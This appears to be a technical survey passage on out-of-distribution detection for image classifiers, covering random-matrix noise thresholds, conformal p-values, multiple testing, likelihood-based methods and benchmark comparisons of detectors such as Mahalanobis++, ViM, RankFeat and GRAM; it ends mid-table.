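If 100 independent features each have mean 0 and variance 1, the eigenvalues of their true covariance matrix all equal 1. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 samples has eigenvalues both well above and well below 1, because with 100 dimensions there are many directions in which the samples can vary unusually much or little by chance.

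The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread. For p independent features with variance σ² and n samples, let q = p/n. When p and n are large, the noise eigenvalues lie between the edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²

and their density between the edges is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²qλ)

In the example, q is 0.25 and √q is 0.5, so noise eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 2.2 is therefore not evidence of a real pattern. With 10,000 samples, the range would shrink to between 0.81 and 1.21, and 2.2 would be strong evidence of one. If there are more features than samples, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the formula describes the rest.

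The edges are exact only in the limit of infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge by an amount proportional to n^(−2/3), so using eight times as many samples with q unchanged reduces the fluctuation to a quarter. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) recommends allowing for this fluctuation before treating an eigenvalue just above the edge as a sign of structure.

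### When a real pattern separates from the noise

Now suppose the data vary more along one direction, with a variance of σ² + θ instead of σ². Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, give the condition under which this pattern produces an eigenvalue outside the noise range:

θ > σ²√q

If the condition holds, the largest eigenvalue is near (σ² + θ)(1 + qσ²/θ). Otherwise, it stays at the upper edge and contains no information about θ.

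In the example, the added variance θ must exceed 0.5 for a pattern to stand out from the noise. A pattern with θ = 1 has a true variance of 2 and produces an eigenvalue near 2.5, clearly above the noise. A pattern with θ = 0.4 leaves the largest eigenvalue near 2.25, the same as with no pattern. Data can still contain weak patterns when the spectrum looks like noise.

The threshold is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered the transition for complex-valued Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein (2004) extended the result to real and non-Gaussian data in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. They also simulated 200 samples of 100 features, with true variances of 3 and 4 along two directions. The theory predicts eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and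 the simulation gave 3.55 and 4.66, so the formula is useful even for fairly small matrices.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector for language models, gives a different condition, θ > σ²(1 + √q). In the example, this would require an added variance above 1.5, although a pattern with θ = 1 already separates. Baik and Silverstein's condition contains 1 + √q, but it applies to the total variance, with σ² = 1. *EigenTrack* seems to have applied it to the added variance by mistake. The detector passes eigenvalue statistics to a trained classifier and doesn't appear to use the threshold directly, so the error probably did not affect the results.

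### Why activations are not a good fit for the law

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that features have mean zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their means are positive unless the detector subtracts them. If 100 independent features each have a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.5, the nonzero means produce an eigenvalue of about 1 + 100 × 0.5² = 26. This is far above the noise edge of 2.25, even though the features are uncorrelated.

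The law also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring positions in an image overlap in content, and a language model's activations at one word depend on the words before it. Suppose the 400 samples consist of 100 different ones, each repeated four times. The estimated covariance matrix is the same as for the 100 different samples, so q is really 1 and the noise range is 0 to 4. A detector that used q = 0.25 would mistake many noise eigenvalues for patterns.

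Some activations may not have a spectrum with a clear edge. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) argues that because a few words are very common and most are rare, the matrices that represent text have heavy-tailed singular values, which decline gradually from the largest to the rest. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes similar spectra in the weights of trained networks and attributes them partly to correlations in the data.

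Ettori and colleagues justify applying the law to language models on the grounds that layer normalization centres the activations. But layer normalization subtracts the average over features at each word, not each feature's average over many words. If the activations at every word were (3, −1, −2), they would average zero at each word, but the first feature would still average 3 over all words.

Noise would be the wrong null model for OOD detection even if activations met every assumption. Activations for ID inputs contain a lot of structure, because the network has learned to respond to those inputs. Distance from the noise law can separate ID from OOD inputs only if the two groups differ in that distance.

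### RankFeat's comparison with noise

Song and colleagues took 1,000 random ID and OOD feature matrices and computed the KL divergence between the distribution of their eigenvalues and a fitted Marchenko–Pastur law, before and after RankFeat removed the strongest pattern from each matrix. The KL divergence is zero if two distributions match and grows as they differ.

| Features | ID before | OOD before | ID after | OOD after |
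|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last block of the network | 18.36 | 18.24 | 17.07 | 15.79 |
| Block before it | 11.27 | 11.18 | 9.84 | 8.71 |

Before the removal, the divergence was almost the same for ID and OOD features, so it would probably have been a poor detector. Afterwards, the OOD features were clearly closer to noise. Song and colleagues conclude that the remaining OOD features are probably less informative than the remaining ID features, which partly explains why RankFeat works.

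Some of the drop in both groups may come from the positive means, since the strongest pattern in a matrix without negative entries often resembles its average. The OOD features also stayed far from noise, keeping 87% of their original divergence in the last block. The table contains only averages, so it doesn't show how much individual images overlap.

The paper also prints the law with the ratio of features to samples inverted. For a matrix of 100 features and 400 samples, the printed formula gives edges of 1 and 9 instead of 0.25 and 2.25. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the divergences themselves are unreliable.

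### P-values from held-out ID inputs

A detector can avoid these problems by using ID inputs as its null model. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with n ID inputs that played no part in training the detector. They compute a suspicion score for each, and then compare a new input's score with these:

p = (1 + number of held-out inputs with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

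For example, if 9 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A detector that flags inputs with a p-value of at most α has a false-alarm rate of at most α, because a new ID input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Its chance of being in the top 1%, for instance, is at most 1%.

The guarantee holds for any score and any ID distribution, as long as the held-out inputs and the new ID inputs come independently from the same distribution. Covariate shift breaks this assumption. If the held-out photos are all sharp, for instance, blurry photos of the same classes may get low p-values.

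The guarantee also does not cover how many OOD inputs the detector catches. A detector that assigns random scores has valid p-values, but at α = 0.05 it catches only about 5% of OOD inputs. With n held-out inputs, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out inputs.

The limit on false alarms holds on average over the held-out sets a user might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually few high scores, which makes the detector flag too many new inputs. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation of the actual false-alarm rate between sets is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 held-out inputs and about 0.2 points with 9,999. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 95%, though the detector may then catch fewer OOD inputs.

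P-values can also help when OOD inputs are rare and most alarms are therefore false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Given m inputs, it sorts their p-values and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most αi/m. It then flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values.

For example, suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs and its user accepts that 10% of alarms will be false. If 50 inputs have p-values of at most 50 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.0005, the procedure flags at least those 50. The user needs at least 1,999 held-out inputs to obtain p-values this small, but doesn't need to know how common OOD inputs are. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with their basic p-values, again on average over held-out sets.

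Other standard procedures fail because all the p-values depend on the same held-out inputs. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the held-out set, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

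### Combining several detectors

Users rarely know which detector will suit the OOD inputs they will encounter, but adding up several scores can hide the signal. Suppose two scores each have mean 0 on ID inputs, and a certain kind of OOD input raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The sum doesn't change, so it can't detect these inputs, although the first score alone could.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a separate p-value for each of K scores and sort them. They flag the input if, for any i from 1 to K, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

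αi / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K makes the procedure valid however the scores depend on one another. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky set of held-out inputs. If the held-out set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. A smaller ε catches more OOD inputs but requires more held-out data.

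With three scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, C is 3.67 and the limits are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The table shows three possible inputs.

| Sorted p-values | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.004, 0.30, 0.60 | Flagged, because 0.004 is below 0.0091 |
| 0.020, 0.025, 0.026 | Flagged, because 0.026 is below 0.0273 |
| 0.020, 0.30, 0.60 | Accepted |

The first input looks very unusual by one score, and the second looks fairly unusual by all three. A test that used only the third input's most suspicious score would have flagged it at α = 0.1. But flagging every input with at least one p-value below 0.1 could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 30%.

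Magesh and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 5,000 held-out images. They combined the energy score with Mahalanobis distances and Gram scores from several layers. A Gram score measures how far the correlations between a layer's channels fall outside the range found in the training data. The table gives the percentage of OOD images detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%, for two networks and two OOD data sets.

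| Detector | SVHN, ResNet34 | SVHN, DenseNet | ImageNet, ResNet34 | ImageNet, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2 | 42.4 | 76.8 | 94.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 82.8 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 82.8 |
| Gram, sum over layers | 96.0 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 80.0 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers by multiple testing | 87.9 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| All scores by multiple testing | 97.1 | 94.6 | 97.0 | 97.2 |

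The full combination is the most consistent, but the comparison favours it. It uses Mahalanobis distances from several layers, while the Mahalanobis baseline uses only one. On ImageNet with the ResNet34, the extra layers account for nearly all of the gain over that baseline. The energy baseline also uses a temperature of 100 instead of the recommended 1, which probably weakens it.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) later applied the same procedure to language models in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*.

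*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof that no statistic can detect every kind of OOD input. If different inputs can have the same score, some can become more common and others rarer while the distribution of scores stays the same. For example, a detector that always gives an image and its mirror image the same score can't distinguish a set of road signs from the same set mirrored. Combining detectors helps only if at least one scores the two sets differently.

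### Likelihood and typicality

A generative model trained on ID data can estimate the probability density, or likelihood, of a new input, and inputs with low likelihood can be flagged as OOD. This method can miss OOD inputs. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own images. They attribute such failures to how strongly backgrounds, colour and texture affect the likelihood of raw pixels.

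Even a perfect model of the ID data can give OOD inputs a higher likelihood than ID inputs. Suppose an ID input consists of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its distance from the origin is almost always close to √1,000, or about 31.6. The density is highest at the origin, so OOD inputs close to it would have a higher likelihood than nearly every ID input.

A typicality test is meant to fix this by checking whether an input has the properties that ID inputs usually have. In the example, it could flag inputs whose length is far from 31.6. Li and colleagues object that the choice of property is arbitrary. If the test used the average of the 1,000 numbers, which is close to 0 for ID inputs, the origin would pass. An input with every number equal to 1 has a typical length, so the length test would miss it even though its average is very unusual.

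Likelihood also depends on how the data are represented. If ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they all have a density of 1. After squaring, the value that was 0.1 has a density of 5 and the one that was 0.9 has a density of about 0.56. The second now looks more suspicious than the first, although the inputs are the same. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio between an input's density under the OOD distribution and its density under the ID distribution would not change. A detector needs this ratio, but ID data can only be used to estimate its denominator.

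A very detailed model can also capture differences that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the animals are split evenly between the two species, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies will give dogs higher outlier scores than cats, which is useless if the goal is to detect other animals.

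Li and colleagues had already shown with a Gaussian model of ResNet-50 features that a better fit to the ID data can make detection worse. They found a similar problem with normalizing flows, generative models that can compute exact likelihoods. They trained flows of different sizes on CelebA, a set of face photos, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. As the likelihood of the faces improved, the AUROC rose and then fell.

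They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error to approximate likelihood. It detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

Ding and colleagues reply that likelihood works better on learned features than on pixels. They pass each image through a pretrained network and train a diffusion model on the feature vectors of in-distribution images. To compute a likelihood, they transform a feature vector step by step into Gaussian noise, whose density they know, and correct for how much each step stretches or compresses the space. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the detector can then process 1,500 feature vectors per second.

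On a vision transformer trained to classify images, the method had an average AUROC of 0.952 over four OOD data sets for ImageNet without using class labels, compared with 0.925 for nearest neighbours. A version that uses the predicted class reached 0.964, slightly above ViM's 0.962. But ViM did better on all five of the other classifiers, for example 0.941 against 0.920 on Swin and 0.909 against 0.828 on a convolutional network called BiT.

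Ding and colleagues also found that models with better likelihoods for ID features were better detectors, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. Both groups used learned features, so the difference between pixels and features can't explain the disagreement. The result may depend on the network. Ding and colleagues used DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, and their method did worse on convolutional networks such as ResNet.

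The two groups agree more about what makes likelihood work. Li and colleagues recommend modelling a simplified representation that keeps only the differences relevant to the task, and a good pretrained network may come close to providing one. The choice of network matters a great deal. With the same likelihood method and test images, Ding and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.932 on DINOv2 features and 0.638 on features from MAE, another transformer trained without labels.

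## How the three families compare on the same tests

The same detector can do well on one network and badly on another, so figures from different papers are a poor guide to which detector is better unless the papers use the same network and images. Papers often differ in one or both. Zhang and colleagues charted the data sets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice. A few large studies avoid this problem by running many detectors on the same networks and images.

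### Forty-four ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein tested 16 detectors on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, using five OOD data sets: NINCO, SSB-hard, textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the five sets, for eight of the detectors. The last two columns show results for two of the 44 classifiers, both ResNet-50s.

| Detector | Average of 44 networks | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
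|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 53.1 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 49.5 | 95.5 |
| GEN | 43.6 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| MSP | 52.7 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 95.9 | 47.3 |
| ASH | 90.7 | 80.3 | 40.6 |

Apart from Mahalanobis++, the detectors that use features have only a small advantage on average. GEN uses only the class probabilities, but it comes within about one point of the plain Mahalanobis distance and beats nearest neighbours. Energy does no better than MSP here, although it clearly beat MSP in its original CIFAR-10 tests.

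The ranking can reverse from one network to the next. On the first ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of all 16 detectors, while energy was no better than guessing. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture but was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of each class together. There, the Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the 16, with twice the error rate of energy. ASH came first on this network, although it was last by a wide margin on average.

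The averages, including ASH's, therefore depend on which networks are in the sample. Of the 44 networks, 28 are transformers and only four are ResNets, the kind on which researchers usually develop methods such as ASH.

Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 on 30 of the 44 networks, and the relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled features had the lowest on six more. These results call for some caution because Müller and Hein proposed Mahalanobis++ themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* provides independent support. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 ImageNet models, and Mahalanobis++ was the best detector in 34% of their cases, more often than any other. The unscaled version was best in 6%.

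The evidence for Mahalanobis++ is weaker on small data sets. Müller and Hein found it best on seven of eight networks with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, with an average FPR95 of 44.1%, compared with 50.9% for nearest neighbours. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, however, found that on small data sets it usually beat the plain Mahalanobis distance but rarely ranked among the best detectors.

None of the 16 detectors is spectral, so the largest comparison of this kind leaves out one of the three families.

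### OpenOOD v1.5 and the later tests of RankFeat

Zhang and colleagues included a spectral detector, RankFeat, in OpenOOD v1.5 (2023). The comparison is now partly out of date because it predates Mahalanobis++ and other recent detectors. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and for the standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
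|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| RankFeat | 0.619 | 0.671 | 0.510 | 0.539 |

No detector ranked first on every test. ASH led on ImageNet but did worse than MSP on the near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, at 0.906, but scored well below MSP on the near-OOD images for ImageNet.

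Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both classified ImageNet about five percentage points more accurately than the ResNet-50, but neither was clearly better for OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance worked better on them. The researchers suspect that most post-hoc methods are tailored to convolutional networks such as ResNets.

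RankFeat did worse than MSP in every column. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the CIFAR-100 results with FPR95 values. RankFeat's FPR95 was 80.6% on near-OOD images, compared with 54.8% for MSP, and 69.5% on far-OOD images, compared with 58.7% for MSP. The AUROCs are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so they are not a second test of RankFeat.

On ImageNet, RankFeat was barely better than guessing. It was worse than guessing on far-OOD images with a ResNet-18 trained on 200 of the ImageNet classes. Its AUROC there was 0.382, which means it tended to rank the OOD images as more familiar than the ID images.

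These results look very different from those of Song and colleagues, who invented RankFeat. In their ImageNet test, RankFeat had an average AUROC of 0.922 and roughly half the FPR95 of the energy score. The most obvious difference between the two tests is the network, which was a ResNetv2-101 in the original and a ResNet-50 in the later one. The choice of OOD images probably does not explain the gap, because both tests used iNaturalist and textures.

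Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the strongest pattern in the activations will behave as RankFeat requires. The results may also depend on which blocks of the network RankFeat uses. The later tests show that users can't expect similar figures on another network, though they don't show that the original figures were wrong.

### One architecture and 56 ways to train it

The two ResNet-50s in the first table suggest that training can matter more than architecture. Krumpl and colleagues tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, none of which aimed to improve OOD detection.

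One model was trained with the original recipe. Others were trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), on distorted or blended images (data augmentation), by contrastive training, or with newer recipes that combine several techniques. The researchers ran 21 detectors on every model, with eight OOD data sets in four categories. The near and far categories held the same five sets that Müller and Hein used. The "extreme" category contained handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" category contained noise and other artificial images.

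OOD detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, though researchers often assume that a more accurate classifier is also a better detector. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). Most of the models in this range had gone through adversarial training, so the correlation may mainly reflect the harm this training does to both accuracy and detection. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues call this a decline, but it is so weak that "no further gain" seems to describe the average better.

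SCALE and ReAct got clearly worse on the more accurate models, while GEN and GRAM, a detector based on correlations between channels, hardly changed. The researchers link the decline to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images and their labels. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

Krumpl and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%. Another 21% came from the interaction between model and detector, the variation that remains after accounting for the average quality of each. This was far more than either explained alone. Without the near-OOD sets, the interaction's share rose to 33%, because those sets are difficult for every detector and partly hide the differences.

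SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 models, at 5.2 out of 21, although its results varied widely. GRAM came second at 6.5, with more consistent results. Its AUROC was on average only 0.017 lower than with the original recipe. GRAM also separated OOD images from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.897 for each.

GRAM's second place is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues had found it worse than MSP on the standard ResNet-50. GRAM's AUROC was 0.617 on near-OOD images and 0.797 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.760 and 0.852 for MSP. The extra categories may explain the difference, since two of the four contain images that look nothing like ordinary photographs, which statistics of low-level activations might detect easily. GRAM's average rank is therefore a poor reason to choose it for detecting unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

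The study also helps explain why ASH performed poorly on the first ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's test. That network has an accuracy of 80.9%, well above the 76.2% of the original training recipe, so it was almost certainly trained with a newer recipe. ASH was the best detector on the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used, which was trained with the original recipe.

Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading methods on established benchmarks a reliable choice for models with standard training. For models trained with newer recipes or strong regularization, they recommend detectors that use feature distances or statistics, such as nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance or GRAM. They advise users who prefer another detector to test it on their own model.

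### Predicting the winner from the features

Krumpl and colleagues show that the best detector depends on training, but users also need to know which detector will suit a new model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict this from the geometry of the features, in a study they posted in November 2025 and later revised.

One study tested 22 detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. It trained VGG-13 with three methods that differ in how the network learns to express confidence or decline to answer. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The study sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the in-distribution data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model.

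Their main measure, AUGRC, is the risk from failures that the detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. For each setting, they used statistical tests on the ranks to find the group of detectors that did not differ significantly from the winner. The table lists the detectors that appeared most often in these groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
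| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares the direction of an input's features with that of the class means, fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses nearest neighbours. Reconstruction error and the residual measure the part of the features that the main directions of the training data can't reproduce. pNML is another output-based score.

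On VGG-13, output-based scores were best when the OOD images were close to the ID data, and feature-based scores became more competitive as the distance grew. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the different pattern on the ViT to a difference in neural collapse, the contraction of each class's features towards their mean. VGG-13 was close to collapse, and its class means lined up well with the classifier's weights. This should favour detectors that use class means or boundaries. The ViT had collapsed much less, and detectors based on features outside the main subspace did better on it.

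The comparison can't show whether the architecture caused this difference, because the ViT was also the only pretrained network. However, the researchers summarized each network's geometry in eight numbers and found that networks with similar geometry tended to have similar detector rankings, even among networks of the same kind. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 and remained significant after controlling for performance on ID data. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone is a poor guide.

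Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to predict, from the eight numbers alone, which detectors would do well on a network. They used it to shortlist detectors for individual ResNet-18s, which were not in its training data, and measured how far the best detector on each shortlist fell short of the best one overall. On far-OOD data, the average shortfall was 0.50, compared with 2.57 for always using CTM, the best single detector. On near-OOD data, the figures were 0.93 and 2.08.

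This comparison favours the shortlists because each contains about eight of the 22 detectors and is scored only by its best member, which a user could not identify without OOD data. Random shortlists of the same size had shortfalls of 1.43 on far-OOD data and 1.46 on near-OOD data, so more than half of the improvement comes from having eight attempts instead of one. On more distant kinds of network (ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs), random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

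The researchers also tried keeping only the directions in which the training features vary most before computing each detector's score. This improved the Mahalanobis distance on VGG-13 in 50 of 64 comparisons, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that irrelevant directions hide the useful ones. However, the Mahalanobis distance was still not among the best detectors.

### Faults in the tests

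Mislabeled images can distort results even when every method is tested on the same networks and images. According to Müller and Hein, most of the OOD sets they took from OpenOOD contain some ID images. When a detector correctly accepts one of these, it counts as an error. If 10% of an OOD set are really ID images, even a perfect detector will have an FPR95 of about 9.5%, because it accepts 95% of those ID images.

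Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images from their CIFAR tests for this reason. NINCO contains no known ID images, so Müller and Hein reported its results separately. Mahalanobis++ improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance by 10.9 percentage points on NINCO and by 7.6 points over all five sets, so its advantage does not come from mislabelled test images.

Other test images are too easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because they contain obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up without recognising any unfamiliar object. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the resized LSUN images as an OOD set, which may have affected some of their rankings.

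Tuning a detector on test data can also give it an unfair advantage. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector among the methods whose inventors did this. In OpenOOD v1.5, which uses separate tuning images, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.880 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, below MSP's 0.907. The Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers had 0.739. Both had easily beaten MSP in their original papers. The networks and OOD images were also different in those papers, so tuning may not be the only cause of the change.

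OpenOOD v1.5 does not fully separate tuning data from test data either. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets. Detectors with many settings may still benefit from this shared source.

Similar problems affect methods that train on sample OOD images. Outlier exposure, which teaches a network to be uncertain about such images, had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883 on CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.81 for the best post-hoc detectors. However, the OOD images it trained on resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, which were quite unlike those it trained on, its AUROC was 0.814, slightly below that of nearest neighbours.

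The choice of near-OOD or far-OOD test images can change which method looks better. On ImageNet, ViM's AUROC was 0.075 higher than MSP's on far-OOD images and 0.039 lower on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues point out that most data sets in the literature are far-OOD. They also found that progress on near-OOD images has been slower, perhaps because researchers designed their methods for the easier far-OOD sets.

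Dividing the OOD data into only two groups can also hide differences between detectors. With CIFAR-100 and a ViT, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that eight detectors tied for first place on far-OOD data when they used two groups. When they used three, one detector stood out on the mid-OOD data and two others on the far-OOD data.

Most tests leave out covariate shift. When Zhang and colleagues included it in their ImageNet test, MSP's AUROC on near-OOD images fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most detectors lost more than 0.10. A detector chosen on a standard benchmark may therefore reject many usable images in practice.

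### Larger networks

Larger networks with more pretraining make detection easier. In Müller and Hein's test, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 48.1% on the smallest EVA-02 network and 17.7% on the largest, while MSP's fell from 64.8% to 27.0%. That 27.0% was lower than the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ on 32 of the other 43 networks, so a better network can help more than a better detector.

The larger networks in this family were also trained on more data, so the figures do not separate the effects of size and data. Their training data included ImageNet-21K, which contains the OOD classes of SSB-hard, so part of their advantage may come from that overlap. Among the 56 ResNet-50s of Krumpl and colleagues, which all had the same size and training data, higher accuracy brought no consistent gain in OOD detection.

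Li and colleagues asked whether further scaling could eliminate the remaining errors. They applied their oracle, the linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features, to 12 models of different sizes. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 the irreducible error. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. This means that in more than one in 20 pairs of an ID and an OOD image, the oracle rated the ID image as more likely to be OOD.

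The error shrank very slowly as models grew. Real detectors also performed well below the oracle, even when Li and colleagues picked the best of six for each model after seeing the results. The six included output-based scores, Mahalanobis distances and ViM.

This limit applies to the features just before the logits, and so to every score computed from the logits. It does not directly apply to detectors that use earlier layers or gradients, which can contain information that the final features lack. "Irreducible" is therefore too strong a word for all possible detectors, but it is fair for most current ones, which could improve little on this test without a change to the network.

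### What ID data cannot determine

Detectors from different families also share a weakness when they reduce an input to a single number. Jaziri and colleagues ran energy, the Mahalanobis distance and another feature-based detector on CIFAR-10 models. All three separated ID from OOD images well and ordered the kinds of OOD images similarly, with flipped or slightly altered CIFAR images close to the ID data and butterflies and handwritten digits farther away. But the scores for different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily, so they were of little use for telling a corrupted photo from a new class. A user might need that distinction to decide whether to repair the image or collect training examples of the new class.

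According to Jaziri and colleagues, theorems by Fang and colleagues (2022) and by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show more broadly that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the distributions. "Learnable" here means PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable, which requires that a method given enough training data will very probably come close to the lowest possible error. For OOD detection, this is possible only with some known relation between ID and OOD data or with restrictions on the set of rules that the method can choose from. For example, no amount of ID data centred on 0 can show whether OOD inputs will be centred on 2 or on −2.

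Training on examples of OOD data helps only if they resemble the OOD data the detector will later receive. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else. Their training examples for the third class were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

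The theorems imply that a detector's success always depends on an assumption about the OOD data. Detectors can still do well on particular tasks, and AUROCs above 0.9 are common on far-OOD images. For output-based scores, the assumption is that unfamiliar inputs produce uncertain or weak logits. For distance-based detectors, it is that such inputs have unusual features, and for RankFeat, that they produce one unusually strong pattern. The benchmark results suggest that each assumption holds for some networks and OOD data and fails for others.

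### Access, storage and cost

The system may also limit which detectors a user can choose. Someone who receives only class probabilities can't compute a Mahalanobis distance. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that MSP, maximum logit and ReAct added little to the network's own running time. Nearest neighbours, ASH and some others could increase the running time by orders of magnitude. Detectors that store features of individual training images also create a privacy risk, because attackers may be able to extract information about those images.

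The table separates spectral detectors from statistical tests, since they have little in common in practice.

| Family | Access needed | Stored data | Cost per input | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Logits; probabilities are enough for MSP and GEN | Usually nothing | Very low, except for ODIN, which needs a gradient and a second run | Accepts OOD inputs that get a confident label; flags ambiguous ID inputs |
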